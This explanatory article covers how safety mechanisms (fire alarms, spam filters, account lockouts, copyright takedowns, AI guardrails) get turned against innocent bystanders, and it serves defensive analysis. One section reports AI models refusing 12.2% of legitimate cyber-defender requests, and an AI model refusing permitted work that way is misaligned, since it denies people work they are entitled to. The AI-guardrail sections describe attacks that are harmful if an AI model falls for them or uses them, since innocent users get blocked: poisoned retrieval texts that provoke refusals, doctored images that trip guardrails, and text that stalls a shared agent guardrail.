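# Safety mechanisms turned into weapons against third parties

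## What it means for a safety mechanism to be used against a bystander

A safety mechanism is a rule, detector or procedure that responds automatically or routinely to a sign of danger or abuse. Examples include fire alarms, spam filters, abuse-report forms and the refusals of AI chatbots. All of them can respond to the sign when there is no danger, so anyone who can produce the sign on purpose can trigger the response and often choose whom it affects.

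In one clear case, a fire alarm went off at about 3:40 on a Sunday morning in January 2017 at the Boston hotel where the Pittsburgh Steelers were staying. The American football team was due to play the New England Patriots that night for a place in the Super Bowl. According to WISH-TV's *Man arrested for pulling fire alarm at Steelers' Boston hotel*, police thought the alarm was a prank against the team and charged a 25-year-old local man, who pleaded not guilty. The Big Lead's *Suspect Arrested After Fire Alarm Pulled at Steelers Hotel in Middle of the Night* reports that the alarms sounded for about half an hour while firefighters checked the building. The alarm woke many of the players, but the team stayed inside while other guests had to leave.

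This story and every later one involve three parties. The attacker fakes the sign. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the mechanism, here the hotel. A bystander is an innocent person or organisation that the response harms. The Steelers were bystanders, and so were several floors of travellers whom nobody had any reason to annoy. An operator who considers only people who might have enemies will miss those travellers, who bore most of the response in Boston.

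The hotel staff made no mistake, because ignoring the alarm would have risked their guests' lives. The mechanism worked as its designers intended, so making it work better is seldom a full answer to this kind of misuse.

### Trigger, decision, response, recovery

Misuse has four steps. The trigger is the sign that sets the mechanism off. The decision is the verdict that a rule or a person produces from that sign. The response is what the mechanism does, such as refusing, removing, locking, stopping or reporting. Recovery is finding and undoing the mistake, and the restoration time is how long the bystander waits for that. At the hotel, the trigger was a pulled handle, the decision came from an alarm system that treats every pull as a fire, the response was an evacuation, and the recovery was a search of the building followed by a reset.

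The obvious way to turn a safety mechanism against a bystander is to fake its trigger. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a network defence that blocks any computer it detects sending attacks. An attacker sends hostile traffic that appears to come from an innocent machine, and the defence blocks that machine. This is framing, which means making an innocent party look guilty to a detector, a moderator or an authority. In a cruder version, the attacker sends out spam with the victim's address as the sender, and the victim's inbox fills with bounced messages and angry replies.

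An attacker can also corrupt a detector's decisions if the operator lets it learn from material that outsiders supply. Barreno and colleagues tried this on SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter. They added messages full of common words, labelled as spam, to the filter's training data, so that it came to treat ordinary vocabulary as a sign of spam. Attack messages made up 1% of a training inbox of about 1,000 messages. The filter recognised 97% of legitimate mail without an attack, but only 47% after an attack with the better of two realistic word lists, even though the attacker hadn't altered the legitimate messages.

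Attackers can rarely change how a safety mechanism responds, but they can choose which response to trigger. If smoke leads to a half-hour evacuation and a bomb threat brings the police and closes the building, a person who wants the building closed will fake a bomb threat.

Repeated false alarms delay recovery because each one makes it start over. In January 2015, someone pulled the fire alarm twice at the Patriots' own hotel before a Super Bowl, as Rapp recalls in a Bleacher Report article on the Boston case. Repetition also wears people out. Barreno and colleagues expect users to switch off a mail filter if they lose enough legitimate mail to it.

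### The same steps in AI systems

Four terms recur wherever the mechanism protects an AI model.

A guardrail is a separate model or filter that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI model and can block it. It differs from safety training, which shapes how the model behaves in general. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents' guardrails as monitors that return "allow" or "block" before each action. The monitors they describe range from keyword lists to full language models that reason before deciding.

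A refusal is a reply in which an AI system declines to do what the user asked. It can come from a guardrail or from the model behind it. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately for disguised harmful requests. Out of every hundred requests, a text guardrail blocked 28 to 30, and the model itself refused another 34 to 44. An operator who wants to undo a wrong refusal has to know which component made it, and a total count of refusals doesn't show that.

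An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by browsing, sending mail or running code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as pursuing goals with much less human oversight than earlier systems needed, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists delegating tasks to other agents among the things they do. Agents read web pages, files and messages written by strangers, and so does the guardrail that checks an agent's next action, so a stranger can leave a trigger where an agent may read it without ever contacting the victim.

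In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI model answers a question using documents fetched when the question is asked. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) divides RAG into a knowledge base, a retriever that picks the stored texts most similar to the question, and a model that writes an answer from the question and those texts. If one of the fetched texts looks like a dangerous request, the model may refuse a harmless question. A single planted text can make the model refuse many different questions.

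With AI systems, unlike fire alarms, an attacker can also get the bystander to bring in the trigger unknowingly. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered ordinary pictures so slightly that people would not notice, yet image guardrails classed them as unsafe. In their scenario, the attacker posts such pictures online, a user downloads one and submits it to a service such as an image editor, and the guardrail rejects the request. The attack worked 78% to 84% of the time on four guardrails, even though the attacker did not know what the user would ask for. The attacker had full access to the guardrails' internals, which is realistic for models that anyone can download but much less so for private ones. The service's records would presumably show the user as the offender, so a service that escalates from rejecting requests to penalising accounts would penalise the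 wrong person. Shi and colleagues could also steer a guardrail towards a chosen category, such as violence or sexual content, which is another instance of the menu problem.

### Accident, induced false positive and bypass

A false positive is an alarm without a danger. A false negative is a danger without an alarm. People often run together three kinds of failure that these two terms help to keep apart:

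| Failure | Is there a real danger? | Does someone cause the error on purpose? | Type of error | Fire-alarm example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental misfire | No | No | False positive | Burnt toast sets off a detector |
| Induced false positive | No | Yes | False positive | A prankster pulls the handle |
| Bypass | Yes | Yes | False negative | An arsonist covers the detector |

The subject here is induced false positives, which security researchers have long recognized as a kind of attack. Barreno and colleagues separate attacks on integrity, which get something hostile past a filter, from attacks on availability, which make the filter block innocent people. Their example of the second kind is a merchant who gets a competitor's customers blocked as intruders. Such an attack is a denial of service because it stops people from using a system, whether or not it takes anything from them.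 *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field from the US standards institute NIST, still uses this division and leaves out flaws that cause failures without an attacker.

In AI, most of the attention has gone to bypassing safety mechanisms, which is known as jailbreaking. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) described attacks that exploit false positives as overlooked, and Shi and colleagues still called them underexplored two years later.

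The categories overlap, since inducing false positives can also get an attacker past a filter. A spammer who gets enough legitimate mail blocked may drive the user to turn the filter off, which lets the spam through. Zhou and colleagues found an attack that harms other agents through neither false positives nor false negatives. Their planted text kept a guardrail reasoning for so long that other agents sharing it had to queue, so the harm to them came from delay rather than wrong verdicts.

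Accidents are by far the most common of the three, at least where records are kept. England had 260,577 false fire alarms in the year to June 2026, according to figures compiled by the Fire Risk Assessment Network. Faulty or oversensitive equipment and similar causes accounted for 178,003 of them, and well-meant calls for 77,028. Only 5,546, about 2%, were malicious. The share was similar in 2024, when malicious alarms fell by 10%, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *Fire and rescue services in England attend 600,000 incidents*. These categories depend on someone judging the caller's intent, so a careful prankster's call may well be recorded as well-meant.

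Operators cannot safely ignore the 2%, because the accidents show what the response can do. A detector cannot observe intent, so burnt toast and a prank may bring the same sirens and fire engine. Anyone evacuated over burnt toast has therefore seen what a prank would achieve. Accidental refusals by AI systems provide similar evidence. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models refused 12.2% of 2,390 legitimate requests from cyber-defenders. An operator's log of accidental misfires is probably the easiest available guide to the harm a deliberate one would do.

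### Why fewer errors of one kind usually mean more of the other

Many detectors give each case a score and act when the score passes a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more real dangers but also more harmless things that resemble them, while a higher one catches fewer of both. For example, a smoke detector sensitive enough to detect a smouldering cable will also go off when someone makes toast.

Changes other than moving the cut-off tend to involve the same trade-off. Barreno and colleagues tried to protect SpamBayes by discarding any training message that made the filter less accurate. With no attack under way, the share of spam it caught rose from 80% to 87%, but the share of legitimate mail it recognised fell from 97% to 95%. The filter labelled most of the additional unrecognised mail "unsure", which is milder than "spam". Harmless cases usually far outnumber dangerous ones, so misjudging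 even a small percentage of them can affect many people.

Designers of AI safeguards report the same trade-off. *OTora* (2026), a study of attacks that make AI agents waste effort, finds that tight limits on abnormal behaviour reduce the damage but raise false positives, while loose limits let the waste continue. Zhang, Guan and colleagues recommend a guardrail that reads images as well as text, but concede that wider coverage will turn away more harmless requests. If a guardrail runs out of time before it finishes a check, the operator must either let the action through and risk a bypass, or block it and deny service to a legitimate user.

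Better information can reduce both false alarms and missed emergencies. A caretaker who looks into the hall before emptying it will make fewer mistakes of either kind. But looking first delays the evacuation, which may be very dangerous in a real fire.

A low false-positive rate on everyday traffic gives little protection against deliberate misfires, because an attacker looks for the cases that the detector gets wrong and sends those. Barreno and colleagues make the general point that many learning systems rely on new data resembling the training data, an assumption that attackers can easily break. Lowering the cut-off makes the attacker's job easier, since a poorer imitation of danger will trigger the detector.

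### Four conditions that make a mechanism useful as a weapon

Plenty of mechanisms misfire without being of any use to an attacker. A mechanism becomes attractive when four things hold:

1. The trigger is cheap to fake.
2. The response falls on someone other than the person who faked it.
3. The bystander's loss exceeds the attacker's cost. Dividing the loss by the cost gives the cost ratio.
4. Recovery is slow.

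These conditions are an untested checklist for reviewers, and a mechanism can meet them to different degrees. The Boston alarm easily meets the first. According to The Big Lead, the handle was in a stairwell near an exit. Pulling it required no password or skill and took about a second. The alarm also meets the second, because it was the guests who had to go outside.

The third depends on whether the police catch anyone. A prankster who gets away loses almost nothing, while a hotel full of people loses half an hour of a winter night and a fire crew is unavailable elsewhere. The man police charged faced three counts and $100 bail, which makes the difference smaller but does not eliminate it.

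On the fourth condition the fire alarm does badly as a weapon. Half an hour is a short restoration time, and nothing stayed locked or deleted afterwards. But restoration time means little without knowing what the bystander needed those minutes for. Half an hour at noon on a Tuesday is a nuisance; the same half hour before a championship game is the whole point of the prank. (The Steelers lost 36–17. They were already the underdogs, and nobody can say what the lost sleep contributed.)

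Making a fire alarm harder to trigger falsely, perhaps with a key or a confirmation step, would be a mistake, because anything that slows down a prankster also slows down a guest who smells smoke. In Boston, the damage was limited after the alarm was pulled, because firefighters could establish within half an hour that there was no fire and police could penalize the person who had pulled the handle.

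## Working out who can set it off and who pays

The four conditions are easy to check on a fire alarm, because everyone knows who can reach the handle and who ends up on the pavement. For a mechanism that exists only as a design, somebody has to work this out, preferably before anyone builds it. The analysis takes four steps:

1. List every trigger, who can produce it, and what it costs them in money, time, skill and risk of punishment.
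2. List every response, whom it falls on, and how long it lasts once the attacker stops.
3. Match each trigger to the responses it can set off. For each pair, estimate the cost ratio.
4. Rank the pairs and redesign from the top down.

An easy mistake in step 1 is to write down what the trigger is supposed to mean instead of what the system detects. A designer writes "someone is guessing a password" when the server has only received five wrong passwords for one username. The second description makes it obvious that anyone who can type the username can produce the trigger. In step 2, it is easy to forget people who are affected indirectly, such as the help desk staff who have to undo the response.

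Packt's *Denial of Service*, part of a guide to a card game for finding security threats, adds a useful question to step 1: does the attacker need an account? If so, there are fewer possible attackers, and the operator may be able to retaliate.

### An account lockout in numbers

An account lockout refuses every login to an account for a while after a set number of wrong passwords. Operators use lockouts to limit password guessing. According to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*, more than 97% of attacks on people's login identities rely on guessing, either many passwords against one account or a few common ones against many accounts.

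Willison (2004) pointed out in *Defending web applications against dictionary attacks* that a lockout lets strangers lock other people's accounts "armed only with their username". MITRE's *CAPEC-2*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, rates the likelihood of such an attack as high.

So the attacker first has to find a username. OWASP's *Testing for DoS Locking Customer Accounts*, an archived test procedure from a non-profit that publishes web-security guidance, explains how login, sign-up and password-reset pages can reveal which usernames exist by responding differently to real and invented ones. OWASP's current *Authentication Cheat Sheet* tells operators to give the same response in every case. That helps only where usernames are hard to guess, and at many organisations the username is the part of an email address before the @ sign.

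The attacker must also send the wrong passwords. The SANS Institute, a security training body, has recommended locking an account for 30 minutes after five failed logins. At that setting, keeping one account locked takes five wrong guesses every half hour, or 240 a day. Keeping 10,000 accounts locked takes 2.4 million a day, or about 28 a second.

An ordinary home connection can handle 28 guesses a second. In *Account Lockouts*, Liu, Squires and colleagues tried the attack on a test account at a multinational with more than 5,000 employees, which had agreed to the experiment. They sent about 200 wrong passwords a minute, enough to defeat even very lenient lockout settings, and the account stayed locked until they stopped. The attack used 13 kilobytes a second, or roughly 4 kilobytes a guess, so 28 guesses a second would use about 110 kilobytes a second.

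Liu and colleagues then found exposed Microsoft login pages at 77% of the Fortune 1000 companies and 58% of the 1,066 universities they checked. They didn't try to lock anyone out, so these organisations are only potential targets, and some may have had settings that would have resisted an attack.

An account lock can also affect services other than the one where someone entered the wrong passwords. At organisations that ran their own Microsoft directory server, a lock on that server applied to every service that relied on it, sometimes including cloud services. A lock triggered through Microsoft's cloud login affected only cloud services. The analysis should therefore treat the same wrong passwords as a separate case for each login page, because the losses differ.

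Calculating a cost ratio requires prices for both the attack and the harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rented server and a supply of network addresses cost the attacker $10 a day, and that a day without access costs an account's owner $200. Locking one account for a day then gives a ratio of 20. If the attacker locks 10,000 accounts and one owner in ten needs to log in that day, the owners lose $200,000 in total. The attacker's bill hardly changes, so the ratio rises to about 20,000.

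Now suppose that only an administrator can unlock an account. The attacker sends five wrong passwords to each of the 10,000 accounts, which takes half an hour at 28 a second, and needs to do nothing more. At five minutes an account, the help desk needs more than 800 hours to unlock them all. An older edition of OWASP's testing guide, the *WSTG*, calls manual unlocking the most secure method but warns of this attack.

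For a company comparing possible designs, the ranking might come out as follows:

| Rank | Trigger | Response | Who can produce the trigger | Who pays, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five wrong passwords | Lock until an administrator lifts it | Anyone with the username | Owner and help desk, until staff reach the account |
| 2 | Five wrong passwords | 30-minute lock | Anyone with the username | Owner, during the attack and up to 30 minutes after |
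| 3 | Many failures from one network address | Block on the address | Anyone who shares the address | Everyone behind the address, until the block ends |
| 4 | Many login prompts sent to the owner's phone | Block on further prompts | Someone who already has the password | Owner, until another way of logging in works |

The third pair could rank higher at a university, where thousands of people may share an address that one bored student can get blocked.

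### What each alternative costs in protection against guessing

An attacker needs 240 wrong guesses a day to keep an account locked, and an intruder can try the same number of passwords. That number is the permitted failures multiplied by the number of locks that fit into a day. With a fixed lock that applies to everyone, raising the number of guesses needed to keep the owner out gives an intruder exactly as many extra guesses. To avoid this trade-off, the operator has to treat the owner and strangers differently, or make a guessed password less useful.

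If the operator counts failures by network address, an attacker's failed guesses slow only the attacker, not the account's owner. But this gives weak protection against anyone with many addresses. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Measurement Study of Authentication Rate-Limiting Mechanisms of Modern Websites*, tested 182 large American sites and found 19 where they could make unlimited guesses by changing address, using rented cloud servers. OWASP therefore recommends counting failures against the account, which can let an attacker lock out the owner. Of the 51 sites where Lu and colleagues found effective limits on guessing, 28 could lock out an owner who had the right password.

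A compromise is to keep separate counts of failed logins for one account. Microsoft's cloud login service has one for locations where the user normally signs in and another for everywhere else, so a stranger's wrong guesses from an unfamiliar location add only to the second. Ten failures trigger a one-minute lock by default. The service doesn't count a repeat of any of the last three wrong passwords, so a phone that keeps submitting an old password doesn't lock its owner out. Liu and colleagues built a similar system in which the owner's home router or a short code added to the username moves a login to a separate count. The owner got in on all 40 attempts with a valid token, and the extra delay was under a fifth of a second.

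Each additional lockout counter gives someone guessing passwords another set of attempts. A hostile colleague or relative may share the owner's familiar location, while an owner travelling somewhere unfamiliar shares a counter with the attacker. Microsoft says it cannot guarantee that a genuine user will never be locked out.

**Allowing more failures.** *DALock* (Blocki and Zhang, 2022) simulated a million users over 180 days. A limit of three failures locked out about 4% of honest users who had mistyped or misremembered their passwords. A limit of ten locked out almost none, but it let a guesser into more accounts.

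NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), whose volume SP 800-63B covers logins, permits at most 100 consecutive failed logins on an account. The operator must then disable the password, and the owner has to attach a login method to the account again. NIST chose 100 partly with six-digit codes in mind, and 100 guesses at a random six-digit code succeed once in 10,000 attacks. Passwords that people choose are far weaker. In *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, researchers who knew users' personal details guessed the passwords of between 12.54% and 31.63% of ordinary users within 100 tries. An operator who allows all 100 failures therefore also needs the rules in NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, which require at least 15 characters where a password is the only factor, and a list of banned passwords long enough to cover what attackers are likely to try before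 they reach the limit.

From the owner's side, a single run of 100 failures also triggers a lasting response, so NIST's limit resembles the first pair in the table. NIST suggests three ways to keep attackers from reaching the limit: a test for bots before each login, waits that grow from 30 seconds to as much as an hour, and signals such as location, timing and browser details. If the waits rise evenly, the hundredth guess comes after about 50 hours. An owner who logs in every day would reset the count before then, but might first have to wait about 40 minutes.

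Growing delays are popular because they slow down guessers and barely affect a person who mistypes once, but they can also make a deliberate lockout easier. OWASP describes a lock that starts at one second and doubles after every failure. Without a ceiling, 17 guesses keep an account shut for a day and a half, compared with about 360 under the fixed 30-minute rule. Blocki and Zhang's own proposal has a similar side effect. Their system counts a wrong guess more heavily if many people use that password, since attackers try popular passwords first and forgetful owners seldom do. On one set of leaked passwords, it cut unwanted lockouts from 4% to 0.5% and stolen accounts from 5.8% to 1.4%. But in their example, someone can deliberately lock an account by guessing just two very popular passwords.

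A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, is the best protection against password guessing. OWASP cites a Microsoft analysis that found it would have stopped 99.9% of account compromises. But a second factor doesn't prevent a lockout attack by itself. Liu and colleagues explain that Microsoft's directory service asked for the second factor only after a correct password, so wrong passwords still locked the account.

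A second factor helps indirectly. Because a guessed password no longer opens the account, the operator can allow more failed attempts or shorten the lock. But the extra tries also make the password more likely to be found by an attacker, who can then pester the owner with login prompts. NIST recommends limiting those prompts, which creates the fourth pair in the table. That pair ranks low because the attacker needs the password first.

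Exempting important accounts from lockout is a poor substitute for any of this. Extreme Networks' *Denial of service implications* describes a product that exempts its administrator accounts, but notes that this may make them targets for password guessing.

For most operators, the sensible choice is probably a second factor, a fairly generous limit on failed password attempts with separate counters for familiar and unfamiliar sources, and a recovery method the owner can use without help. OWASP suggests letting users reset a forgotten password even while the account is locked. The owner can then get back in once the reset email arrives, instead of waiting for the attacker to stop.

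### Why a measured false positive rate misleads under attack

A lockout follows a fixed rule, so anyone can count the failures needed to trigger it. Many other mechanisms rely on a statistical detector, whose supplier will usually quote a false positive rate. In step 3, that rate is easily mistaken for the chance that the mechanism hits a bystander.

Suppose a detector looks for accounts that send fraud. One account in 1,000 is guilty. The detector flags 95% of guilty accounts and 0.1% of innocent ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged account is guilty:

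P(guilty | flag) = P(flag | guilty) × P(guilty) ÷ P(flag)

The denominator covers everyone who gets flagged, guilty or innocent:

0.95 × 0.001 ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.999) = 0.00095 ÷ 0.001949 ≈ 49%

In a million accounts, the detector flags 950 of the 1,000 guilty ones and 999 of the 999,000 innocent ones. Just over half the flags are wrong, even though the detector clears 99.9% of innocent accounts, because guilty accounts are so rare.

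Now an attacker goes after 1% of the innocent accounts and gets 60% of those flagged. The other 99% still face the ordinary rate of 0.1%, so the share of innocent accounts that the detector flags becomes

0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00699

and a flag is right much less often:

0.00095 ÷ (0.00095 + 0.00699 × 0.999) = 0.00095 ÷ 0.007933 ≈ 12%

The detector still flags 950 guilty accounts, but the number of innocent accounts it flags has risen from 999 to about 6,980. An operator who tests it again on ordinary accounts will measure the same 0.1% false-positive rate and conclude that nothing has changed. Targeting about one innocent account in 600 is enough to double the number of false flags.

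Buying a better detector may not help either. Suppose a new version flags only 0.01% of ordinary innocent accounts, a tenfold improvement. Without an attack, about 90% of its flags are correct. Under an attack that still succeeds 60% of the time, the share of correct flags rises only from 12% to 13.5%, because the attacker causes almost all the false flags and the new version doesn't prevent those.

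An operator needs to know how often someone who is trying to cause an error succeeds, and only deliberate testing can measure that. NIST already treats deliberate attempts separately for face and fingerprint recognition. It requires that a system wrongly accept no more than one in 10,000 impostors who make no effort to deceive it. For impostors who present a fake, it recommends a separate test with a limit of 7%, which is 700 times as high. Those systems err by letting an impostor in, whereas the fraud detector errs by accusing an innocent person, but in both cases errors are more likely when someone is trying to cause them.

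Whether 12% is tolerable depends on what happens to a flagged account. If the owner only has to confirm a phone number, the 6,980 innocent people lose a minute each. If the account is deleted, even the original 49% was far too low to act on without another check.

### Where the cost ratio stops helping

A cost ratio goes out of date when the attacker's costs change, and those costs tend to fall. OWASP notes that software or paid services can solve many of the picture puzzles meant to keep out bots. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) predicts that language models will collect personal details about a victim on their own and tailor password guesses to them. Collecting those details would also turn up usernames. A pair that ranked near the bottom because each victim took an evening's work can move to the top once software does that work, so the ranking needs to be redone when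 the tools change.

The ratio of damage to the attacker's cost grows without limit as the cost approaches zero, so a trivial nuisance that costs nothing to cause can outrank a serious harm that costs $50. Rough bands, such as "free", "under $100" and "needs an insider", are safer than calculating an exact ratio. The ratio also leaves out motive, and someone with a grudge may spend more than the damage is worth.

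Bystanders' losses are harder to estimate than the cost of an attack because, as in Boston, they depend on what the bystander needed the time for. An operator can look up the price of renting a server, but not whether an account's owner had a filing deadline on the day of the lockout. Asking a few dozen bystanders what a day's lockout would have cost them last month would give better estimates than guessing.

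Averages hide the worst cases. Imagine 10,000 lockouts, of which 9,999 cost $10 each and one costs $200,000. The average is $30, so a pair with a uniform loss of $40 would rank higher. Similarly, the fraud detector under attack flags 0.7% of innocent accounts overall, but 60% of those the attacker targets. A separate column for the worst plausible loss to one person would show such cases, and any pair with an intolerable loss in that column should go to the top whatever its ratio. The $200,000 case is rare only when lockouts happen at random, and an attacker who knows about the deadline can trigger a lockout that morning.

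## Handling takedown notices that may be false

A takedown notice asks a host, a company that stores or links to other people's material, to remove some of it. A completed form triggers the removal, and if the notice is false, the bystander harmed is whoever posted the material. A server can count wrong passwords, but a host usually can't tell from a notice who owns a photograph or whether the uploader has a licence, so it often acts on the sender's word.

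The best-documented procedure is the American one for copyright. Congress created it in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), and it is codified at 17 U.S.C. 512.

### From notice to restoration

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, a notice needs six elements:

1. a signature
2. the copyrighted work
3. the material to remove and where to find it
4. the sender's contact details
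5. a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the owner, its agent or the law has not authorised the use
6. a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner

In a takedown notice, the penalty of perjury applies only to the sender's claim to be authorized to act for the copyright owner. A film studio that demands the removal of a review it knows to be lawful may owe damages, but it does not commit perjury, as a stranger posing as the studio would.

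After receiving a takedown notice, the host must remove the material "expeditiously", a term with no set number of hours, and promptly tell the uploader. An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice. It must include the uploader's name, address and telephone number, consent to a lawsuit in federal court, and a statement under penalty of perjury that the uploader believes in good faith that the removal was an error. The uploader therefore has to swear to the substance of the dispute, although the sender of the takedown notice did not. The host forwards the counter-notice to the sender and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the sender has gone to court by then.

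Restoration therefore takes at least two weeks, even if the uploader replies within the hour, and it can easily take longer. In June 2007 YouTube removed Stephanie Lenz's 29-second video of her small children dancing to a Prince song. As the Ninth Circuit's *Lenz v. Universal Music* recounts, Universal objected that her first counter-notice lacked the proper perjury wording. She found a lawyer who would work for free, tried again, and got the video back in mid-July, about six weeks after its removal. Delay matters more for a campaign advertisement than for a family video, because an advertisement removed ten days before an election would still be offline on election day.

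Hosts don't have to follow the notice-and-takedown process, but those that do gain a safe harbor that protects them from paying damages for their users' infringements. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) puts these damages at $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement is wilful. A host that notifies uploaders and honours counter-notices also avoids liability for removing lawful material.

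Suppose, using invented figures, that removing a lawful page costs the host $5 in staff time, and leaving an infringing page up costs it $75 on average, allowing for how rarely owners sue. Removal is then cheaper for the host whenever the chance that the notice is right exceeds 5 ÷ (5 + 75), or about 6%. This threshold doesn't account for the uploader's loss.

To keep the safe harbor, a host must also have a policy of terminating repeat infringers' accounts. On YouTube, three copyright strikes at once end the account and remove all of its videos, according to the digital-rights group EFF (2019). An attacker can therefore threaten years of someone's work by filing a few false notices.

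### Why senders of false notices seldom pay

Section 512(f) is supposed to deter abuse. Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that something is infringing owes damages, including legal costs, to the people harmed. Lenz sued Universal under this section.

Universal owned the rights to the song, and the dispute was about fair use, the doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, news reporting and teaching. An assistant in Universal's legal department had searched YouTube for Prince songs and added Lenz's video to a list of more than 200 videos to remove. His guidelines required him to check whether the song was the focus of the video, but did not mention fair use.

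The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a sender must consider fair use before sending a notice and is liable for failing to do so. But the court also held that a sincere belief that the use is not fair is enough, even if that belief is wrong and unreasonable. To win, the uploader has to show what the sender actually knew. The one alternative is to prove wilful blindness, which means that the sender thought fair use highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out, but Lenz, the uploader in this case, had no such proof.

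One of the three judges thought Lenz should have won without a trial, because a sender who knows that it never considered fair use also knows that it has no basis for its statement. The majority left a jury to decide whether Universal's review amounted to considering fair use. When the court issued its amended opinion in March 2016, the case was almost nine years old and no jury had heard it.

Lenz established that an uploader can sue without having lost money, but a nominal award doesn't cover a lawyer's fees. EFF points out that copyright owners can collect statutory damages automatically, while the target of a false notice has to prove the extent of the harm. Loren (2011) found that uploaders brought few claims under 512(f) and that early rulings had weakened the provision. In 2019, EFF still described successful suits by recipients as rare and suits by hosts as practically nonexistent.

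The provision still has some force. Google's copyright form warns senders about a company that had to pay more than $100,000 in costs and legal fees after targeting material protected by fair use. That may worry an established company with a legal department, but it is unlikely to worry a sender who uses a false name, as is common in the worst cases.

### Rivals, extortionists and impersonators

Google (2023) accused two men in Vietnam of using at least 65 Google accounts to send false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. The men appeared to be connected with T-shirt websites, and most of their targets also sold T-shirts. Some notices were sent in the name of Amazon, NBC News or Taylor Swift. One, supposedly sent on behalf of Elon Musk, targeted a shirt with the words "Pharmacy Technician".

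A careful reader would have doubted that notice. But Google was receiving requests against more than 600 million web addresses a year, and it told the court that it often has to rely on senders' statements. The 117,000 false requests, spread over several years, equal about 0.02% of a single year's requests. They would barely have changed an overall error rate, even though a shop removed from search results might have lost most of its customers.

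Google's *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses* lists the damage as over 100,000 businesses' websites removed, and millions of dollars and thousands of hours of staff time lost. The first figure probably counts web addresses rather than businesses, since one shop can have thousands of addresses. The defendants never responded to the lawsuit, and in September 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), permanently barred them from sending Google false notices and from opening Google accounts. Google had asked for no money, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. The defendants already had 65 accounts, and the order seems unlikely to stop them from opening more.

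Christopher Brady of Omaha used false takedown notices for extortion. Engadget (2019), citing YouTube's complaint, reported that he filed claims against Minecraft video makers, then demanded $150 to $300 through PayPal, or less in bitcoin. He threatened to file another claim, which could cost them their accounts under YouTube's strike system. Tubefilter (2019) adds that he used at least 15 identities. He demanded so little that paying may have looked safer than fighting.

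YouTube also alleged that one target was the victim of swatting, a hoax emergency call that brings armed police to someone's home, soon after sending a counter-notice. It suspected that Brady had taken the address from the counter-notice. He settled within two months, apologised, admitted sending dozens of false notices and agreed to pay $25,000, so no court tested the swatting allegation. Even if the allegation was false, the process has a clear weakness, because targets who use a counter-notice to get their material restored reveal their home address to the attacker.

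Impersonation can also harm the company whose name the attacker uses. In *Bungie v. Minor*, filed in 2022, the game studio Bungie accused a player of sending 96 notices while posing as the contractor that protects its copyrights. The notices targeted fans' videos and some of Bungie's own, and angry players blamed Bungie.

Some senders also fabricate evidence. Tewari (2022), a researcher at Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices, described the method in *Over thirty thousand DMCA notices reveal an organized attempt to abuse copyright law*. Someone copies a critical news article to another site, gives the copy an earlier date, and reports the original as the infringing version. A reviewer who only compares the two pages would mistake the copy for the original. A search engine has better evidence in its own records of when it first found each page.

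Police officers have also tried to get copyright filters to block recordings of them, without sending a notice, by playing music while being filmed. In 2021 Vice reported that an officer in Beverly Hills had played a Sublime song while an activist filmed him for a live stream. Later that year a sheriff's deputy in Oakland played Taylor Swift and told the people filming that the video couldn't go on YouTube. It went up anyway and spread widely. In this tactic, the person filming uploads the music meant to trigger the filter, much as an unwitting user submits a doctored picture to an image guardrail.

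### How many notices are bad

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests from more than 108 million in Lumen's archive, submitted over six months and nearly all sent to Google's web search. In 4.2% of the sample, the work named in the request plainly didn't match the material it targeted, which would mean about 4.5 million such requests in the whole set. Nearly 30% were questionable in some way, such as possible fair use or a poor description of the work. These figures are weak evidence of malice, because automated senders make many honest mistakes.

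The number of takedown requests has since grown sharply. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google Search processed over five billion in 2025, many of them for pages it had never listed. A request to remove a page that isn't there can take up a reviewer's time, even though it harms no uploader. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) says that staff at the company, which runs WordPress.com, processed 838 unusable reports from one monitoring company, Enforcity, in the second half of 2025. The reports were AI-generated and concerned material that Automattic didn't host. Automattic suspects that such companies earn money for each report, valid or not.

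YouTube separates deliberate abuse from honest error, and breaks its figures down by reporting tool. It counts a request as abusive if reviewers think the sender probably lied about owning the copyright. YouTube published these results for July to December 2023:

| Tool | Who can use it | Removed | Rejected as abusive | Rejected as invalid | Removals followed by a counter-notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
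| Public web form | Anyone | 86.30% | 6.17% | 6.48% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | Limited access | 94.93% | 0.96% | 4.04% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise Webform | Limited access | 98.60% | 0.00% | 1.34% | 1.5% |

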